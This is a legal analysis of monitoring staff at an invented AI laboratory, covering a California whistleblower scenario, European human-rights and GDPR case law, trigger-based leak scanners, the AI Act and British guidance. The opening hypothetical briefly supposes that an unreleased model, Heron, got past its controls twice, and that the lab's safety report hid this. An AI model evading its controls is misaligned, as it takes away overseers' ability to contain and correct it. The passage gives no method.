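Suppose the invented laboratory is in California and develops models powerful enough for SB 53 to apply. A researcher who tests dangerous capabilities writes to the attorney general from her work account: "We wrote in our safety report that Heron never got past its controls. It got past them twice in March. I've attached the logs." The laboratory's software flags any outgoing email that contains the word "Heron", the code name of an unreleased model.

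The scan is probably lawful under federal law, because she signed a monitoring agreement when she was hired. Its legality is less certain under California law, because the attorney general's office has not agreed to monitoring and the software scans the email in transit. The laboratory would be legally safer if the software checked the stored copy after the message was sent.

It should not hold the email back. A false safety report would violate SB 53, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. The law forbids company policies that prevent her from reporting it, and a filter that quarantines mail to the attorney general would be hard to distinguish from one.

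A reviewer can probably open a message to see why the software flagged it, since no general rule makes reading it illegal. Once he sees that it is a whistleblower report, he should stop reading and pass it to a lawyer outside the researcher's chain of command, and her manager should not be told. Suppose the manager does find out and gives her a poor performance review a month later. If she shows that the report contributed to the review, the laboratory has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that she would have received the same review anyway. The laboratory can defend a poor review much more easily if the manager never knew about the report.

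The laboratory may investigate what she wrote about Heron, and it has good reason to, because SB 53 may require it to correct its safety report. It may also ask whether she attached more than she needed to. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses secrets in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. Logs of the two incidents should qualify, but the full training code probably would not. Neither law would protect copying a journalist into the email.

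The laboratory should not search the archive for colleagues who share her concerns. If several of them had discussed the problem as a matter of their own working conditions, the search could violate labour law. If the search led to discipline, each of them might have a retaliation claim.

The laboratory could avoid most of these risks by exempting regulators' addresses from the scan. This would reduce security only slightly, since sending a training method to the attorney general doesn't help a competitor. The exemption should apply only when every recipient has an exempt address, because otherwise a thief could avoid the scan by copying a regulator on the message.

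## European law on monitoring at work: Bărbulescu v. Romania

An American company can usually make monitoring lawful by telling its staff about it and having them sign. A European company must also tell its staff, but it has to be able to show that it needed the monitoring and read no more than necessary. These requirements favour monitoring based on triggers over blanket surveillance, although European regulators have rejected some triggers too.

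The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom (UK). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls the use of personal data in the European Union, and the UK has kept its own version. Both apply to monitoring at work, and they matter for AI research because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is based in Paris and several American laboratories have European offices.

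### Forty-five pages of private messages

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the dismissal of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest. His employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for using the internet and photocopier for private purposes. The notice included the warning "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed it between 3 and 13 July.

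The company started recording his messages on 5 July. On the afternoon of 13 July, managers showed him charts indicating that he used the internet more than his colleagues and asked him to explain why. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Within the hour, they produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his private account. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

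The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. One of them reasoned that reading the messages was the only way to check his claim that they were about work. A first panel of the European court sided with Romania by six votes to one, but the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, reversed that decision by eleven votes to six.

The convention binds governments, so the judges had to decide whether Romania's courts had protected Bărbulescu from his employer. They held that the courts had not, because the courts never properly examined what he had been told about monitoring, how much the company had read or why it needed to. The employer's ban on personal use did not decide the case, since "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The judges awarded Bărbulescu €1,365 for his legal costs and no damages.

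### Six factors applied to a laboratory

The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national courts to weigh. Suppose the invented laboratory moves its 3,000 staff to Paris and must choose between two schemes. Under the blanket scheme, it stores every message and lets security officers open any of them. Under the trigger scheme, software checks the 15,000 messages a day that go to outsiders against a list of secrets, passes those it flags to a reviewer, and keeps no copy of the rest. If the software wrongly flags one message in a thousand, the reviewer opens 15 innocent messages a day, and the average employee has one opened about every 200 working days.

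**Notice.** Employees must know about the monitoring before it starts, and the notice should be clear about its nature. The warning Bărbulescu signed fell short because it did not say that the company might read the content of his messages. Both trigger-based and blanket monitoring could meet this standard. The laboratory could satisfy it by telling employees "we store everything and may read any of it", so this factor does little to limit blanket surveillance.

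To assess the extent of monitoring, courts should distinguish between monitoring the flow of messages and monitoring their content, and ask whether the employer monitored all messages or only some, for how long, and how many people saw the results. The blanket scheme does badly on each of these. The trigger scheme does much better, but it still runs permanently and examines content. In Bărbulescu, the Court did not decide how much it counts against an employer when only software has read a message.

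Under Bărbulescu, an employer needs a stronger justification for reading the content of messages than for logging traffic. A Romanian court had cited the risk of staff disclosing trade secrets, but the Grand Chamber dismissed this as theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to that risk. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out scanning the messages of anyone who is not already a suspect. A laboratory could reply that the judges were discussing the complete recording of one man's conversations, and that thefts from AI companies have led to criminal convictions. That is a good argument for checking whether staff are sending out secrets, but it does little to justify letting a security officer read their personal chats.

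Courts should ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim by less intrusive means than reading the full content of messages. In *Quon*, by contrast, the American justices refused to require the least intrusive search. A laboratory in Paris that wanted an archive would have to explain why tighter file permissions and export logs would not be enough. The same question applies to triggers. If matching exact copies of secret files catches most leaks, the laboratory needs a further reason to have a language model interpret everyone's email.

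Courts should consider how monitoring affected the employee and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared. Bărbulescu lost his job, the most severe penalty available, and the Romanian courts had not taken this into account. An archive of researchers' messages could easily be used for other purposes. A trigger that flags possible secrets is easier to limit to its purpose, but a reviewer who opens a false alarm may still learn that a researcher is applying for jobs elsewhere. The laboratory would therefore need a rule against acting on such discoveries.

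**Safeguards.** The employer should not be able to read the content of messages unless it has warned the employee that it might, and the employee must be able to challenge the monitoring in court. The Romanian courts never established whether managers had already read Bărbulescu's messages when they first asked him for an explanation. A trigger scheme can record when each message was opened and under which rule, which a judge can check. If officers may open any message, a log would show what they opened but not whether they had a good reason.

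National courts weigh these factors together and have considerable latitude. On the facts above, though, the blanket scheme would need an exceptional justification, while the trigger scheme would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

### Records of calls count too

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025) that records of who contacted whom also need protection, so a laboratory cannot assume that it avoids these rules by logging only those. Petro Guyvan's employer suspected that he had been abroad on days when the attendance register showed him at work. It asked the phone company for 13 months of roaming records from his work phone, which he was also allowed to use for private calls. The records gave the date and length of each call, the country and the other person's number, but no content.

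The Ukrainian courts held that none of this was personal data. The European judges disagreed, and pointed out that the employer was entitled to the records to work out who should pay for the calls. It had instead used billing data to find out where Guyvan was. It had also obtained the numbers he called, which it didn't need to locate him. The judgment became final in February 2026.

The judges held only that Ukraine's courts should have assessed the search, not that it was unjustified. Still, a laboratory that keeps network logs for maintenance and later searches them for a leaker would face the same question about its change of purpose.

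### What suspicion can justify

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted covert surveillance that would have been hard to defend without a prior suspicion. Stock losses at a supermarket near Barcelona had risen from €7,780 in February 2009 to €24,614 in June. The manager told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the doors, but not about the hidden ones above the tills. Within ten days, the footage had shown employees stealing goods or helping others to steal them. The company dismissed 14 people, and five of them complained to the court.

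The Grand Chamber found no violation, although the employer had failed to inform staff as Spanish law required. The losses were large and several people seemed to be working together, so warning any of the staff might have defeated the purpose of the filming. It covered only the area around the tills and stopped once the thieves were identified. Only the manager, the company's lawyer and a union representative had watched the footage before the workers learned of it.

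The suspicion did not have to concern a named person, and the hidden cameras filmed everyone at the tills. If training settings that 20 people could open were leaked, a laboratory might similarly spend ten days scanning those people's outgoing mail for the settings, and show the results only to a lawyer and a staff representative.

But the judges stressed that supermarket tills are open to the public, and that people can expect much more privacy in a closed office. Private messages are at least as sensitive as what happens in a closed office. The court also refused to accept that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing could justify hidden cameras. A laboratory could reduce the legal risk by telling all staff in advance that, if a document leaks, it may scan the mail of people with access to it without announcing each scan.

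### Why consent rarely works

Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The first requirement is hard to meet at work. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that employees are unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer's request to switch on monitoring, because they may fear the consequences even if the employer intends none. Regulators also presume that consent was not free if it was a non-negotiable part of a contract.

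That would invalidate most of the consent described so far, including signed monitoring agreements and log-on banners. The board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. It gives the example of a film crew in an office, where employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. The volunteer test of a classifier suggested earlier could probably meet this standard if the laboratory treated those who declined exactly the same as those who took part.

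Employees can also withdraw valid consent at any time. The Greek regulator holds that an employer can't then continue processing their data on a different legal basis, according to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*. The regulator fined the accounting firm PwC over its handling of staff data, as Birketts reports in *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*. Consent would therefore be a poor legal basis for leak detection even if employees gave it freely, since a thief could withdraw it.

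According to the board, even valid consent does not legitimise collecting data that is not needed for the stated purpose.

### What employers rely on instead

Most employers that monitor staff rely on their "legitimate interests", another of the GDPR's legal grounds. The employer must have a lawful purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the employees' rights must not outweigh the employer's interests. The Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, advised employers relying on this ground to use the least intrusive method of monitoring and aim it at a specific risk. Its advice appears in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, which is not binding but which the board still cites.

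A legal duty is a second ground. Banks that record calls because EU financial law requires it don't have to show that their own interests outweigh their traders' privacy. An international agreement to halt AI research could create a similar duty for laboratories, but European legislators would first have to enact that duty, because the GDPR recognises only duties under EU or national law. Showing the messages to inspectors from outside the EU would also raise the question of whether their governments protected the data adequately.

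Employers and staff representatives can also agree on rules, as German works councils often do. In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited what they can agree to. A German company wanted to test Workday, a personnel system, and had agreed with its works council to send a short list of details, such as names and work phone numbers, to its American parent. The works council's chairman complained that the company had also sent pay details, tax numbers and marital status. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a test. Meta could similarly have used fictional emails to train its agents.

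The court ruled that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary test of necessity, and that judges must be able to fully review whether they do. Staff representatives usually know the workplace well, but they might accept a convenient compromise that weakens everyone's protection. A works council therefore couldn't make an open archive lawful by voting for it. Its agreement could still improve a narrower scheme by specifying the triggers and who may see the results.

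### Before and after the software raises a flag

An employer must write an impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for staff. The assessment has to describe the system, explain why it is necessary and set out how the employer will reduce the harm. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the employer must consult the regulator before starting. The FDA's managers began recording Robert Smith's screen a day after discussing a letter, and that timing would have made these requirements hard to meet.

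The GDPR also requires data minimisation: an employer may hold only the data its purpose requires, and for no longer than necessary. Work chat makes this harder because it contains remarks about health, politics and union membership, which the regulation protects more strictly than other personal data. An employer that discards unflagged messages avoids storing most of these remarks.

People also have a right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that seriously affects them and is based solely on automated processing. If monitoring flagged a researcher, the laboratory could not normally dismiss her on a risk score alone. Automatically suspending her access to the computing cluster might also break the rule if it stopped her from doing her job.

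A suspension may still count as an automated decision even if a manager approves it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. The manager has to be able to disagree with the software and sometimes do so.

### Which triggers the regulators accept

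The Working Party's opinion contains some of the most specific official advice on triggers. One of its examples is a device that decrypts all of a company's internet traffic to look for attacks, and could also log everything staff do online. The Working Party considered the full log disproportionate. The employer could set the device to block suspicious traffic without keeping a permanent record or, if it needed some logging, to store data only when the device detects an incident. Storage would then depend on a trigger, and there would be no full log to search later. The employer should also consider leaving out private webmail, online banking and health sites, and could offer staff an unmonitored connection.

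Another example is almost exactly a leak scanner, a program that checks outgoing email for confidential data. The Working Party accepted that such a program could be lawful but worried that false alarms would expose innocent messages, including personal ones. It wanted users to know the program's rules for flagging emails, and the program to warn senders before a flagged message goes out so they could cancel it.

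This is excellent advice for careless leaks. If two-thirds of the Paris laboratory's innocent senders removed the suspicious passage after a warning, reviewers would open 5 innocent messages a day instead of 15. Someone who ignored the warning would also have less excuse. But a spy could use the warnings to learn which wording gets through. Security agencies keep their triggers secret for that reason, and the opinion doesn't resolve the conflict between warning senders and keeping triggers secret. A laboratory could perhaps publish the categories it scans for, such as unreleased code names, and let a staff representative inspect the exact list.

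In a third system, a transport company put cameras in its drivers' cabs and kept the recordings only when a trigger, such as sudden braking, occurred. The Working Party still rejected it, because the cameras filmed the drivers continuously and the company could have prevented accidents by other means, such as automatic emergency brakes. Limiting what an employer keeps does not make the surveillance proportionate. By the same reasoning, a screen recorder that deletes everything except flagged moments could still be unlawful.

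The opinion also treats keystroke logging and screen capture of people working from home as disproportionate, and warns that monitoring can deter employees from reporting wrongdoing internally. In general, it advises giving much more weight to prevention than to detection. At OpenAI, that would have meant tightening access to the shared code first.

### What courts and regulators have punished

Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the best-known case on keystroke logging in July 2017. A company told its staff that it would log their internet traffic and use of its systems, then installed a program that recorded every keystroke on a web developer's computer and took regular screenshots. It dismissed him after the records indicated that he had worked on a computer game and on jobs for his father's business during office hours. The court refused to consider the records because the company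 had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it installed the program, and it ruled his dismissal invalid. It also held that his silence after the announcement did not count as consent.

German law admits some improperly gathered evidence. In 2023 the same court allowed an employer to use footage from an openly visible camera to prove deliberate misconduct, even if the filming had broken data-protection rules.

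France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024. The company's software counted an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The company used it on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 to assess their remote work, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*. The software also took regular screenshots and classed websites as productive or unproductive, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports, and two cameras continuously recorded video and sound in the office and rest area.

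The inactivity counter was a behaviour trigger, but a bad one, because an idle keyboard is hardly evidence of wrongdoing. Making it technically narrower would not have helped, because the employer was measuring the wrong thing.

In a larger case against Amazon, the CNIL fined the company's French warehouse business €32 million in December 2023, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Handheld scanners tracked workers in real time and produced figures on their speed and idle time. OlarteMoure's *France fines company for worker surveillance* reports that the regulator also thought it disproportionate to keep all the data for 31 days. But in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and ruled that some of the real-time tracking was lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M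 over warehouse monitoring*.

That decision suggests that even continuous monitoring can be lawful if it is closely tied to running the business. It supports a laboratory that wants to log jobs on its computing cluster, but gives much less support for reading chat, because the scanners recorded the movement of parcels, not conversations.

Covert monitoring has also led to a fine. Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) describes a company that hid cameras to catch thieves, as the Spanish supermarket had. Unlike the supermarket, the company could not show that the measure was temporary and proportionate.

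Individual employees recover little in damages. The German Federal Labour Court awarded the works council chairman €200 in May 2025, after the Court of Justice's ruling on works agreements, Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports. The threat of a fine is a stronger deterrent, because the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. None of these cases involved a narrow scanner for leaked secrets, so the legality of such a scanner still depends mostly on the general principles.

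### The AI Act and mood detection

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude software that judges the tone of written text, so the mood monitoring that some American security specialists recommend would not break this rule if it inferred a researcher's resentment from her words alone.

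The GDPR would still apply to the text scanner, and its operator would have trouble showing that scoring everyone's mood was necessary. The Commission reads the safety exception as protecting life and health, not property, so preventing the theft of trade secrets would not qualify. A laboratory might argue that some AI research endangers lives, but it would have to connect that danger to its staff's emotions.

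The act also treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as "high-risk". Suppliers will have to test and document these systems, and employers will have to inform staff beforehand, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. An insider-threat scoring system would probably be high-risk, but a simple program that looks for exact copies of a file might not count as AI. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

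### British guidance and proposals for change

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance follows the European approach in most respects. Employers should choose the least intrusive method that works, seek workers' views and assess the impact on them. They usually can't rely on workers' consent. They may monitor people secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime or gross misconduct, with approval from senior management and for a limited time.

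Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes some of this easier for security teams. It lists purposes, including national security and the detection of crime, for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. Obtaining trade secrets for a foreign state is a crime in Britain, so a laboratory investigating suspected espionage could skip that weighing, though the monitoring must still be necessary. The act also relaxes the restrictions on automated decisions, but people keep the right to have a human reconsider them.

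The EU is considering both loosening and tightening its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would, among other things, make it easier to use personal data to develop AI and to automate some decisions. A month later the European Parliament asked for a new law on algorithmic management, the use of software to supervise and direct workers. An EU directive that member states had to implement by 2 December 2026 already covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. It forbids platforms to use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Extending that ban to all employees would make it much harder to justify using a language model to read staff chat.

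### Would these rules block necessary security?

Security specialists can fairly object that this law was made for shops and sales offices. The employer in López Ribalda could wait until it had lost tens of thousands of euros because stock can be replaced, but a laboratory can't recover a stolen training method. Even the first violation of a halt on dangerous research might cause serious harm. If a laboratory needs evidence of misconduct before it can watch anyone closely, it may get that evidence too late to prevent the damage.

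European law does allow exceptions for security. Article 8 of the convention lets public authorities interfere with private life if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes that include national security and public safety. The GDPR does not cover a state's own national-security activities and lets governments restrict some data-protection rights by legislation for security reasons. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, even if a private organisation operates them.

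A company can't claim these exceptions merely by calling its research dangerous. A parliament would normally have to pass a law that defined the threat and the monitoring, and courts could review it. The nearest precedent is a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice on phone and internet records. Under it, governments may order companies to keep such records about everyone only while the country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent authority must be able to review it. The ruling concerned records of who contacted whom, when and where, and an order to store the full text of researchers' messages would be more intrusive and harder to defend.

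Without such a law, a laboratory can still justify monitoring by showing that it is necessary, which becomes easier as the possible harm grows. It could justify strict monitoring of the few people who handle model weights, or a scanner for a short list of secrets, before anything had gone wrong. The objection is stronger for leaked ideas, which narrow triggers often miss. A European laboratory might have to accept some of these leaks, even though an archive could have caught them, or persuade a government that the danger warranted an exception.
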